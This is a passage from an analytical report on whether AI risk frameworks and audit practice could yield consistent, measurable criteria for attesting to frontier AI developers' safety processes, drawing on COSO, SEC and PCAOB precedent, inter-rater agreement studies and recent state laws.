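| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

The rankings are similar but not identical. Anthropic and OpenAI are at or near the top in every column, and xAI is at or near the bottom. The rankings differ mainly on Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI's researchers put Meta one percentage point ahead, while the institute's reviewers in December put Google DeepMind a full letter grade ahead. The gap was even wider in AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, which gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

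Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to scope. They scored only the frameworks, in which Meta made more explicit commitments and Google DeepMind used more discretionary wording, while other graders also considered research and reports on individual models. SaferAI's first ratings, which TIME reported in October 2024, fit this explanation. SaferAI considered all public documents and rated Google DeepMind's risk management "weak" and Meta's "very weak". Since then, SaferAI has changed its method, but Meta has also published a framework, so scope may not be the only explanation.

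Scope explains less of the difference in the table, because the institute's grades there are for safety frameworks alone. The institute took its four indicators for this area from SaferAI and, at least for the July edition, also drew on SaferAI's evidence, but its own reviewers did the scoring. They come closest to being a second set of assessors using the same criteria. The comparison is loose, because the reviewers did not have to follow SaferAI's 65 checklists or its weights, and several companies had revised their frameworks by July.

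Outsiders cannot find out how far the institute's reviewers agreed with each other, because the institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. It leaves reviewers to weight the indicators within each area, and it acknowledges a tension between this discretion and consistent grading. The July edition does describe one split, over the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. Criteria for an attestation would have to specify what a practitioner should conclude from missing evidence.

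Matching rankings would also be less useful to a practitioner than to a journalist or an investor, because an attestation opinion states whether one company met the criteria. Two assessors could rank five developers identically and still disagree about whether any of them passed. Scores also vary widely with the benchmark. In 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six companies' published policies against 42 practices recommended by the British government. Anthropic came first there too, but with 82 per cent. This does not contradict SaferAI's 34 per cent, which was based on different documents and criteria, but a practitioner could not use either score to decide where a pass mark should be.

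### Correcting agreement for chance

When researchers do measure agreement, the simplest figure is the share of items on which two assessors gave the same answer. This overstates how well the criteria work, because two people who answered at random would also agree on some items. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

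kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two practitioners examine the example developer and mark 72 items as met or not met. The items could be the AI RMF's 72 subcategories.

| | Second practitioner: met | Second practitioner: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First practitioner: met** | 40 | 9 | 49 |
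| **First practitioner: not met** | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| **Total** | 49 | 23 | 72 |

The two assessors agree on 54 of the 72 items, or 75 per cent. Each marked 49 items as met (68.1 per cent) and 23 as not met (31.9 per cent). If they had assigned those marks at random, both would have chosen "met" on about 46.3 per cent of the items (0.681 × 0.681) and "not met" on about 10.2 per cent (0.319 × 0.319). Chance agreement is therefore 56.5 per cent, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.565) ÷ (1 − 0.565), or about 0.43. They matched on about 13 more items than the 41 expected by chance, out of a possible 31 more.

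Researchers usually call a kappa of this size "moderate", but that level of agreement would be uncomfortable for someone relying on a practitioner's opinion. Each practitioner would report 23 failures, but only 14 would appear in both reports. Both would give the developer 49 out of 72, so comparing the totals would not reveal the disagreement.

The importance of the disagreement would depend on which items were in dispute. The practitioners might still reach the same overall conclusion if all 18 concerned record-keeping, but they could reach opposite conclusions if just one was whether the developer had to test a model before its own staff used it, even if they agreed on everything else. Kappa in this form can't distinguish between these cases because it gives every item the same weight. Attestation standards do not set a minimum kappa.

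Raw agreement is especially misleading when a company passes almost every item. Suppose each practitioner found only three failures among the 72 items, with no overlap. They would agree on 66 items, or 92 per cent, but kappa would be slightly below zero. The criteria would have been no use for locating the failures, which is the main reason for hiring a practitioner.

High agreement can also come from criteria that require very little. All six companies that Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", and the researchers suspected that the wording was too broad or vague. Assessors would rarely disagree about a criterion that every company meets, but readers couldn't use it to distinguish between the companies.

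### What studies of agreement have found

No known study has had several assessors independently apply the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 to one organisation, which would be the best test of the two frameworks. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) comes close for the AI RMF, proposing a questionnaire based on it for scoring the maturity of an organisation's AI governance. The paper predicts that its scoring guidelines will lead to "vast variations in evaluator behaviors", partly because evaluators might disagree about what counts as evidence. It did not measure this variation, but its authors had little reason to exaggerate the weakness of their own tool. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) used a language model to do the scoring in a stress test of the AI RMF, so its results do not show whether human assessors would agree.

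Better agreement figures exist for narrower questions. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), two researchers independently answered yes or no to whether each of ten AI developers disclosed each of 100 kinds of information. They agreed on 85.2 per cent of the 1,000 answers, with a kappa of 0.67. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which covers 13 companies, raw agreement rose to 89.4 per cent of 1,300 answers. These results are respectable, and the researchers attribute them partly to narrow yes-or-no criteria.

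Assessors can also agree when they use graded scales, if they are rating a published document. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), pairs of volunteers with backgrounds in AI research rated published evaluations of AI models on a four-point scale. They gave identical ratings in 85.4 per cent of 390 cases. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.75 for reports issued with a model's release and 0.83 for later reports.

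Agreement was lower when assessors had to judge how strong a control was. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated 30 instances of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating in 60 per cent of cases and were within one point of each other in all but one. Kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the calculation penalised larger gaps, though neither figure is precise with only 30 ratings. The disagreements were concentrated where documents described a practice, such as scanning software for vulnerabilities, but the assessors had no separate record to confirm that it was enforced.

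The weakest agreement comes from a study of AI models' answers, not companies' processes. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses on mental health. Only about 27 per cent of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. Agreement was poorest on the items with the highest stakes. The experts disagreed because they held different views of what an AI system should do for a person in distress, not because they were careless. As a result, when one gave a high score, another tended to give a low one.

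Assessors agree fairly well on whether a document contains something, less well on how strong a control is, and badly on what is acceptable if the criteria leave that to them. This order is plausible, but the studies differ too much in subject and statistics for an exact comparison. An opinion on a frontier developer's safety processes would require all three kinds of judgement. Most AI RMF subcategories that call for documentation resemble the first kind. MEASURE 2.6, which requires a judgement on whether a system is safe enough, resembles the last unless someone sets a limit in advance.

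None of the assessors in these studies had to judge a dangerous-capability test, which is probably the hardest part of the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, states in its report on third-party assessments that a lack of technical standards for capability evaluations can lead assessors to design and analyse their studies inconsistently, "making it difficult to compare results". The forum's members are among the companies that assessors would examine, and they might prefer not to be compared. But the report supports outside assessment in appropriate contexts, and the problem it describes is practical. If one assessor tests a model's knowledge of viruses with written questions and another watches novices try to follow the model's instructions in a laboratory, their results will not be comparable even if both do the work well.

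Repeating a developer's own test avoids only some of this difficulty. According to the forum, models can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in the wording of a question, and they do not always give the same answer twice. Two assessors could therefore follow the same procedure and get different scores, which would matter most for a model close to a threshold.

### Scoring a document and testing a process

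The scorecards and most of the agreement figures are based on documents. An attestation would also have to establish whether the developer followed its processes, which requires different evidence. An assessor scoring the example developer's framework would give it credit for promising to test every model before any use. The three weeks of untested internal use would not affect the score, because they appear only in the company's logs.

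The graders acknowledge this limit. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report, although the company's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute assumes that companies' official reports are truthful, and it cannot assess how companies protect model weights because they rarely disclose this. The Frontier Model Forum says that when reviewers examine a developer's safety reasoning, the documentation shows "intended designs rather than operational implementations".

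The institute's July edition includes a real case that resembles the example developer's lapse. OpenAI disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", though it may have finished its own tests earlier. The institute recommended that the company evaluate the risks of internal use before it begins, yet OpenAI led all nine companies in the risk assessment area. Because the reviewers chose their own weights, a reader cannot tell how much the delay counted against OpenAI.

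Access to a company's records would probably improve agreement on some points. Two practitioners with the logs would seldom disagree about when staff first used a model. The assessors might also have avoided many of their disputes over security controls if they could have asked for proof that the scans took place. When the transparency researchers sent their initial scores to the 13 developers in 2025, the companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 18.9 disclosures out of 100. The two scorers had disagreed on only about 11 in 100, so missing or unclear information may have been a bigger source of error than differences in judgement.

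More evidence would not settle disputes over what a criterion means, such as the one over MEASURE 2.6.

### How much disagreement the standards tolerate

A defender of the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 could reply that these studies set too strict a standard. Attestation standards allow for professional judgement and do not require identical conclusions, and the SEC accepted COSO despite its reliance on judgement. Unlike most of these scorers, practitioners can also question staff and ask for more records, and a colleague usually reviews the work before anyone signs. A kappa of 0.43 between two people working alone might rise considerably under those conditions.

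Rejecting criteria because two assessors differed on a quarter of the items would be unreasonable, particularly if the disputed items were minor or the ratings were only one step apart. The absence of studies on the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 is not evidence against them. Practitioners would normally judge whether criteria are suitable by reading the text and drawing on experience, not by running an experiment.

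However, the reply covers only disagreements that judgement can resolve. The transparency researchers settled their differences by discussing them and going back to the scoring criteria, which suggests that the criteria usually contained an answer. The mental health experts could not have done that, because they disagreed about the right standard. Disputes over a late test or an acceptable level of risk are more like the mental health experts' disagreement, since neither framework contains the answer. Two practitioners at the same firm might still agree on a position after discussing it, but practitioners at another firm could agree on the opposite one.

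## The objectives and principles that criteria for frontier developers would need

A defender of the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 could ask for the same leniency that the SEC showed COSO. COSO's first principle asks a company to show a commitment to integrity and ethical values, which an auditor cannot quantify. In its 2007 guidance, the SEC also wrote that words such as "reasonable" allow a range of conduct and do not imply a single conclusion or method.

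However, COSO has never had to do the whole job, because auditors use it alongside other rules that supply most of the precision.

### What COSO could rely on

The SEC narrowed COSO to a single objective, reasonable assurance that a company's financial statements are reliable. Managers therefore do not have to evaluate computer controls that only make the business more efficient.

Accounting rules, which in the United States are generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), then define what counts as a failure. If a company records a January sale in December, its December revenue is wrong by the amount of the sale, and any two accountants would calculate the same error. The SEC tells managers to start with how GAAP applies to their business and then consider "what could go wrong" in each part of the financial statements. Managers following COSO's general advice to assess risks therefore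 look for particular errors.

COSO itself contributes the list of elements that should be "present and functioning" in a good system. The exact list seems to matter less than having one. A Canadian framework that the SEC also accepted has twenty criteria, which can be regrouped under COSO's five components. By the same reasoning, it would matter little whether criteria for AI safety followed the AI RMF's four functions or the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

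Finally, a regulator had named COSO as suitable, so no practitioner had to defend the choice alone. Even with this support, companies that began complying in 2004 asked for more guidance, which the SEC did not provide until 2007.

AI safety already has most of the general principles that criteria would need, since both frameworks cover roles, risk assessment, monitoring and correction, though their legal recognition is recent and partial. The field lacks an agreed objective and specific rules for assessing dangerous capabilities, comparable to GAAP's rules for reporting revenue. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports little agreement on the key risks and finds it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

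Brown draws a similar lesson from audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, where the large accounting firms could handle the procedural duties but criteria for how algorithms behave were mostly missing.

### Sources for a defined objective

The objective of criteria for frontier developers could come from the developers themselves, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or California's and New York's laws on frontier models.

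| Source | Who wrote it | What it fixes | Attribute under most strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own safety framework | The developer | Whatever the developer chooses, sometimes down to a date or a test score | Objectivity |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Independent experts working for the European Commission | Four risks to assess, the steps of the assessment, deadlines for reporting incidents | Measurability |
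| California's and New York's frontier AI laws | State legislatures | A definition of catastrophic risk and the topics a framework must address | Completeness |

**The developer's own framework** can be the most measurable of these, because the company knows its systems and can name exact tests, dates and people, as the example developer did when it promised to test every model before any use. But the company can also rewrite the promise. Suppose the example developer changed "before any use" to "before public release" during the second week of untested use. A practitioner who applied the new wording to the whole year would find no exceptions. The practitioner could insist on the version in force at the start of the year, but the weaker version would still be in force at the start of the next.

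A framework can weaken without any change to its text. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out that some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have deployed. Such a company's limit could loosen as soon as a competitor released a dangerous model without safeguards. The practitioner would also need evidence about the competitor's model, which the client could not provide.

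**The EU Code** is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The experts circulated several drafts for comment before the final version came out in July 2025, so a practitioner could reasonably regard this as due process. The Safety and Security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models and requires them to assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. It is much closer to the six safety processes than either the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001.

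However, each developer defines its own risk tiers and criteria for accepting a risk, so practitioners would face the same problem as with risk tolerance in the AI RMF. The Code requires the full assessment before a model goes on the market. For earlier stages, the developer chooses the points at which it runs lighter tests. The example developer could probably follow the Code without choosing internal use as one of those points.

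State laws come closest to publicly defining the harm that safety processes are supposed to prevent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through routes such as weapons assistance or a model evading control. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York's amended RAISE Act and a newer Illinois law share California's core template.

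The figures look like the fixed amounts that auditors use in finance, but they measure a disaster after it has happened. A practitioner cannot find part of a catastrophe in a developer's records the way an accountant can find a misstatement in the books, so criteria based on these laws would still need to identify observable warning signs, such as test results.

The laws leave most of that detail to developers. DLA Piper (2026) summarises them as requiring large developers to publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In California, the framework must also describe the developer's approach to using national standards, international standards and industry best practices, according to the official digest on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That description could cover the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. But the laws set no minimum quality for tests, so a developer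 could discuss every required topic in its framework and still plan weak ones.

Under the legal duty to comply, the example developer would at least face consequences for breaking its promise that it would not have faced for breaking a voluntary pledge. But the duty would also give the company a reason to promise less. California lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public would see the change but could not prevent it.

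### A sample objective

The state laws describe the harm, the EU Code lists the main ways it could happen, and a good company framework shows how precise a commitment can be. The objective and principles below illustrate how criteria might combine these sources, but they do not come from any published standard.

> The developer's processes provide reasonable assurance, throughout the year, that nobody uses or obtains a model unless the developer has measured its dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required at the measured level are in place.

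This objective deliberately leaves out fairness, privacy and the model's business value, much as the SEC left out most of what COSO covers. It needs no separate clause for the theft of model weights because it applies to anyone who "obtains" a model.

The objective also defines any use of an unmeasured model as a failure, whatever a later test finds. The example developer's three weeks of such use would be a failure even though the test found nothing alarming, and the lenient practitioner who accepted the late test under MEASURE 2.6 would have no text to support her reading.

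The words "throughout the year" depart from financial practice, where the SEC requires managers to assess their controls as of the last day of the financial year. If they repair every material weakness by then, they may conclude that the controls are effective, although they may need to disclose the repairs. This makes sense for annual accounts, which a company can correct before publication. It would be a poor rule for model weights, because a company that improves its security in November cannot recover a copy stolen in March.

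### Five sample principles

COSO's 17 principles have close equivalents for a frontier developer. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, 2026) lists all 17. Five equivalents are enough to show the form, and each has points of focus, as in COSO.

| Sample principle | Sample points of focus | Nearest COSO principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer sets capability thresholds in advance that are at least as strict as a published outside list. | Each threshold names a capability and a test result. The response to crossing it is in writing before training ends. The year's first version applies all year. | 6: specifies suitable objectives |
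| 2. The developer measures each new model's dangerous capabilities before anyone outside the testing team uses it. | Testers make a determined attempt to draw out the model's best performance. The access system withholds the model until a completed result is on file. | 7: identifies and analyses risk |
| 3. The developer matches its safeguards, including protection of the weights, to the measured level. | People who did not build the safeguards try to break them. The developer repeats these attempts after major changes. | 10: selects and develops control activities |
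| 4. Someone who does not answer for the launch date approves internal use and release. | The approval cites the test results. The board learns of every refusal that managers overrule. | 3: establishes structure, authority and responsibility |
| 5. The developer finds, records and corrects departures from these principles. | Staff compare access logs with test records every month. Employees can report a departure without reprisals. | 17: evaluates and communicates deficiencies |

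The first principle addresses the bias in developers' own frameworks by holding their thresholds to an outside list. A company could still write its thresholds in its own terms and make them stricter than the list, but not weaker. The principle therefore depends on that list, and nobody has yet published one that practitioners generally accept.

### Applying the second principle to the example developer

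A practitioner applying the second principle would first examine how the developer enforced its testing rule. Staff could open a new model without a test on file, so the rule worked only when everyone remembered it, even though its wording looks sound. The SEC makes a related distinction in finance. Some controls, such as those that shape a company's general conduct, affect errors only indirectly, and managers are unlikely to find them sufficient on their own. The practitioner would therefore have grounds to record a design weakness covering all ten models, including the nine tested on time, which a count of late tests would miss.

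The developer might answer that points of focus are not a checklist and that it had another control, such as an employee who granted access by hand. That answer would be legitimate if the employee checked for a test result each time. But somebody granted access to one model three weeks early.

The practitioner would then compare dates and find the one late test. If forty employees used the untested model and twelve of them were writing its tests, the other twenty-eight would clearly fall outside the exception. There could still be disputes over an engineer who tested the model in the morning and used it to write product code in the afternoon, unless the developer had specified beforehand who was on the testing team and what their duties were.

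Judging the quality of the tests would remain the hardest part. "A determined attempt" is better than "appropriate testing", but two experts could still disagree about whether a developer had made one. They might want to know whether the testers let the model use software tools, how many attempts it had at each task, and whether anyone compared its help with what a person could find without it. Brown notes that there is no settled answer to how many of a model's outputs make a sufficient sample.

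A principle is too general to include all of these details. COSO leaves the equivalent details for finance to GAAP. Criteria for frontier developers would probably need two documents. The first would contain the objective and principles, which could stay the same for years. The second would be a technical schedule with the outside list of thresholds, the minimum requirements for each type of test, and binding definitions of terms such as "new model" and "use". If the definitions appeared only among the points of focus, a developer could argue that it didn't have to follow them.

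The schedule would be hard to keep current. A new model may make an old test too easy within months, whereas drafting, public comment and approval can take a year or more. A standing committee with short comment periods could reduce the delay but not remove it. Practitioners would sometimes have to report that a developer met a schedule that specialists already considered outdated. Readers would still learn more from such a report than from one attesting compliance with a risk tolerance they had never seen.

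### Compliance reviews and AI Assurance Levels

Some outside review can happen without such a schedule. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, asked for views on AI accountability, commenters disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before people had agreed on criteria. The agency took a middle position in *AI System Evaluations* (2024), saying that audits should at least be able to check a company's claims about its systems and its governance controls, and that audits with broader aims should ideally use standardised and transparent methods. Two later proposals for frontier developers differ on how much outside benchmarks should add to a company's own claims.

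Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent party review whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews when the paper appeared. The reviewer could use the framework as it stands, translate it into controls and check each one, or translate it into processes and rate each one's maturity. For the example developer, the promise to test before use might become a control under which the access system blocks any model without a completed test.

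The proposal is practical now because it does not need any outside standard. It acknowledges that a compliance review does not establish whether the framework is adequate, and leaves that to a separate kind of review.

The least demanding version of the review would be hard to turn into an attestation. One of the four largest accounting firms would examine documents about how the company intends to govern itself, using the framework as written. The company would tell the public that the review took place but not the result. If the framework was too vague for consistent evaluation, an accountant could not issue an attestation report using it.

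The most thorough version is much closer. Accountants work with specialists in the relevant risks, examine technical systems as well as documents, check a comprehensive set of controls every 12 months and publish a summary. But translating a framework into controls means deciding what its vague passages require. If the reviewer does this, they are writing part of the criteria, and another reviewer might write them differently. The developer should therefore publish the translated controls before the review begins.

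*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors judge a company's practices against regulations and the industry's best practices as well as the company's own policies. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can provide.

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best of current practice. The authors recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
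- **AAL-2** gives auditors more access to confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and takes in risks across the whole company. The authors consider it a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

These levels resemble accountants' limited and reasonable assurance, but they also differ in what the auditor examines. An AAL-1 audit can mainly support conclusions about a particular system, while higher levels cover the organisation. In both schemes, a higher level gives readers better evidence but no benchmark to judge it against. An auditor with AAL-2 access would probably discover the example developer's three weeks of untested use quickly, but would still need criteria to decide how it affects the conclusion.

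Brundage and colleagues partly recognise this and call for auditors to define metrics and criteria themselves, so that auditors don't merely confirm the approach a company has chosen. That would reduce the developer's influence, but it could recreate the situation under the Digital Services Act, in which readers must compare auditors' criteria before they can compare companies. They also recommend a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee auditors, with government-approved standards. Such a body could eventually make the criteria uniform.

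The proposed scope is also much wider than the single objective that helped COSO. It covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. One opinion on all four would need criteria for each and a rule for combining them. An opinion on severe risks alone would be more manageable to start with, provided its title did not suggest that it covered the rest.

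The paper calls for protecting audit criteria from gaming, which conflicts with the requirement in attestation standards that a report's users be able to see the criteria. Exam boards handle a similar conflict by publishing the syllabus and the pass mark but keeping the questions secret. A technical schedule could likewise list the capabilities, the testing methods and the limits without disclosing the test questions.

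### Who could write the criteria

COSO may seem the obvious body to write these criteria, and it has already published on AI. Its first paper, which TSCPA's *Considering Recent COSO Guidance* dates to 2021, applied COSO's enterprise risk management framework to companies adopting AI. In February 2026 COSO released a second, by Emett and four co-authors, one of whom works at Meta. It applies COSO's internal control framework to businesses that use generative AI for tasks such as matching invoices, forecasting demand and summarising regulations. It sorts these uses into eight types and gives minimum expectations for controlling each.

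Some of the guidance would suit a frontier developer, such as its advice on controlling who can build, deploy and use AI. But it is mainly about keeping a company's operations, reporting and compliance reliable when AI makes mistakes or changes unexpectedly. A bank could use it to supervise a chatbot that drafts reports, but it is not about the dangerous capabilities of a new model.

It also has a lower status than the 2013 framework. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) explains that the document is neither a formally issued control framework nor an update to the existing one, and that it does not contain a complete set of risks or controls. Practitioners should not presume it suitable merely because COSO published it. It is more useful for showing that an author can keep the 17 principles and write new expectations for a new subject.

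The AICPA committee responsible for the trust services criteria could most directly produce criteria that accountants could use, because it is a designated body. But neither the AICPA nor COSO's sponsors specialise in virology or attacks on AI systems. They would need help from the evaluation organisations and government laboratories that do, and probably from developers' own staff, whose influence on the thresholds would need limits.

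### Who could recognise them

Some states have already given the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 a role in law. Dhiman notes that Colorado's original AI Act let a company accused of a violation cite its use of either one as a basis for an affirmative defence. That act dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and Colorado repealed and replaced it in 2026. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a comparable defence to companies that substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile.

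This kind of recognition is weak evidence that a framework contains suitable criteria. A court considering a defence hears both sides and can judge one company's conduct on the facts, so the framework's text need not lead two independent assessors to the same result. The SEC, by contrast, recognised COSO for use in audits.

California has begun to create institutions that could do something similar. SB 813, signed in September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a scheme for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have required a commission to write both minimum compliance standards and more advanced safety standards for assessing AI systems.

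The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is more modest. The agency must publish criteria for selecting verifiers by January 1, 2028. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two verifiers with the same state designation could judge a late test differently. Developers do not have to hire a verifier.

The law does provide some elements of due process. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must align its procedures with existing audit and assurance standards where practicable. The Transparency Coalition, which advised on several of the state bills, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that state lawmakers are using the AI RMF as a baseline. However, SB 813 as enacted does not name the AI RMF. It refers in general terms to existing standards and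 frameworks, which leaves the agency free to choose something more precise.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its General Assembly ordered the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether the state should have a framework for independent verification organisations and to consider, among other things, whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" exist for levels of risk. This question is close to the measurability test in attestation standards. The commission's report was due on November 1, 2026, but the commission does not appear to have published it by early December.

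The main congressional proposals of late 2026 would create a federal regulator for frontier AI within the Commerce Department, Transformer reported that December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law by December 4. Such a regulator could recognise criteria much as the SEC did, and NIST is already part of that department. But creating a regulator would not by itself determine what the criteria should contain, and one of the proposals, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards.

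Illinois may create a need for such criteria sooner. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

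Carahsoft, a technology distributor, summarizes the audit as a check of compliance with the developer's own framework, while Latham & Watkins refers more broadly to a compliance audit. The difference may be small in practice, because the act leaves much of the detail to the framework. Unless someone publishes outside criteria before 2028, auditors in Illinois will probably have to rely heavily on promises developers wrote themselves. The example developer could prepare for the audit by building an access system that blocks untested models or, more easily, by deleting the words "before any use" from its framework.

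## Judging how serious a deficiency is

The sample principle requires a developer to measure each new model before anyone outside the testing team uses it, so every practitioner would record the example developer's late test as a failure. They would still have to decide whether that one failure means the safety processes as a whole failed.

Auditors of financial controls grade failures by severity, which avoids the problems with two simpler rules. If every failure led to an adverse opinion, meaning an opinion that the processes did not meet the criteria, almost every company would get one, and readers could not tell whether the failure was a missing signature or an unprotected model. A rule that passed a developer whenever most of its controls worked could pass one that had failed to test its most dangerous model that year.

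### The grades in financial reporting

The PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007) is the standard for auditing US public companies' controls over financial reporting. Those controls are supposed to prevent material misstatements, which are errors or omissions in the accounts large enough to matter to investors.

| Grade | Meaning | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time | Tells managers in writing |
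| Significant deficiency | One or more deficiencies, less severe than a material weakness, that deserve the attention of those who oversee financial reporting | Tells the board's audit committee in writing |
| Material weakness | One or more deficiencies that leave a reasonable possibility of the controls missing a material misstatement | Tells managers and the audit committee in writing, and gives an adverse opinion |

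To grade a deficiency, auditors consider how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be. Likelihood depends on factors such as how easily someone could steal an asset and how much judgement the figures require. Magnitude depends on the sums and the volume of transactions exposed to the deficiency. Auditors do not have to put a percentage on the likelihood.

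The grade also does not depend on whether an error occurred. A company can have accurate accounts and a material weakness in the same year, because the accounts may be accurate only by luck.

Several deficiencies can add up to a material weakness. Suppose one employee can both approve and pay invoices, and nobody checks the bank statements. Either problem might be tolerable alone, but together they could let a large false payment go unnoticed.

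A compensating control can lower a deficiency's grade. The SEC defines a compensating control as one that achieves the objective of another control that did not work properly. If a manager compares every large payment with its invoice, that check might catch what the missing approval would have caught. The control counts only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a material misstatement, so a quick look at total monthly spending would probably not be enough.

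One material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion, even if the other controls work well. Managers may not describe their controls as effective "except" for a material weakness, but they can say the controls are ineffective for specific reasons.

According to the SEC's *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007), some commenters wanted to raise the likelihood threshold from "reasonable possibility" to "reasonable likelihood", and one proposed a chance greater than 50 per cent. The SEC refused, partly because a higher threshold would have let companies carry more risk before disclosing it, which could have raised doubts about what "effective" meant.

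The definition of a significant deficiency is deliberately looser. The SEC's *Definition of the Term Significant Deficiency* (2007) explains that the agency left out likelihood because the grade is mainly meant to get problems reported to auditors and audit committees. The agency also declined requests for numerical thresholds. Companies do not have to disclose significant deficiencies publicly, which is partly why many commenters accepted that companies would report different things. The threshold for changing the published opinion needs to be firmer.

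### COSO's own test

These three grades come from the SEC and the PCAOB. COSO instead tests for a "major deficiency", which severely reduces the likelihood that an organisation will achieve its objectives. A major deficiency exists if managers determine that one of the framework's components or relevant principles is not present or not functioning, or that the components do not work together. The organisation then cannot call its system of internal control effective.

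COSO is stricter than the PCAOB in that it does not let strength in one component or principle make up for a major deficiency in another. However, managers can consider controls listed under other principles when they decide whether a principle is functioning.

For the example developer, the result of this test would depend on whether the principle of measuring models before use was functioning. One practitioner might say it was because it worked nine times, while another might disagree because nothing prevented staff from opening an untested model. If the second practitioner was right, the developer would fail the test however well it protected the model weights. The practitioners could not resolve their disagreement using COSO's phrase "severely reduces".

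US public companies seldom have to resolve such arguments using COSO alone, because COSO tells companies subject to the SEC's classification rules to use only the SEC's definitions and guidance. Copying COSO's principles for frontier developers without adding a regulator's grades of severity would therefore omit something auditors rely on. Some of COSO's own advice would also bring back a familiar problem, since it tells organisations to evaluate deficiencies in light of their stated objective and their own risk tolerance.

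### Major and minor nonconformities

Certification bodies grade nonconformities as major or minor. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for these bodies, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. *Major nonconformity* (ISO, 2015) adds that auditors can classify a nonconformity as major if they have significant doubt that effective process control is in place. Several minor nonconformities with the same requirement can also amount to a major one if they show a systemic failure.

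Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity. For a minor one, the body only has to review and accept the client's plan for correcting it, and can check the results at the next audit.

A 2018 case in European Accreditation's *Definition of nonconformity* shows how this can work. A company seeking quality management certification had left two required topics out of its management review. The certification body graded this as minor because the company's quality department had dealt with both topics elsewhere. The company changed its review template, promised to use the new method the following year, and received its certificate. The person who submitted the case objected that the body had certified a client after its own audit showed the client did not meet every requirement. The published answer defends the two grades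 and notes that intended results can differ even between similar organisations.

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which sets the rules for certifying AI management systems, adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, so auditors would presumably start from the same grades at the example developer. They could call the late test major, because an access system that opens untested models casts significant doubt on process control. They could also call it minor, because the developer eventually tested all ten models, nine of them on time. In that case, the developer could receive a certificate based on a plan to fix the problem. If the next audit was a year away and the developer kept building at the same rate, it could release another ten models before anyone verified the fix.

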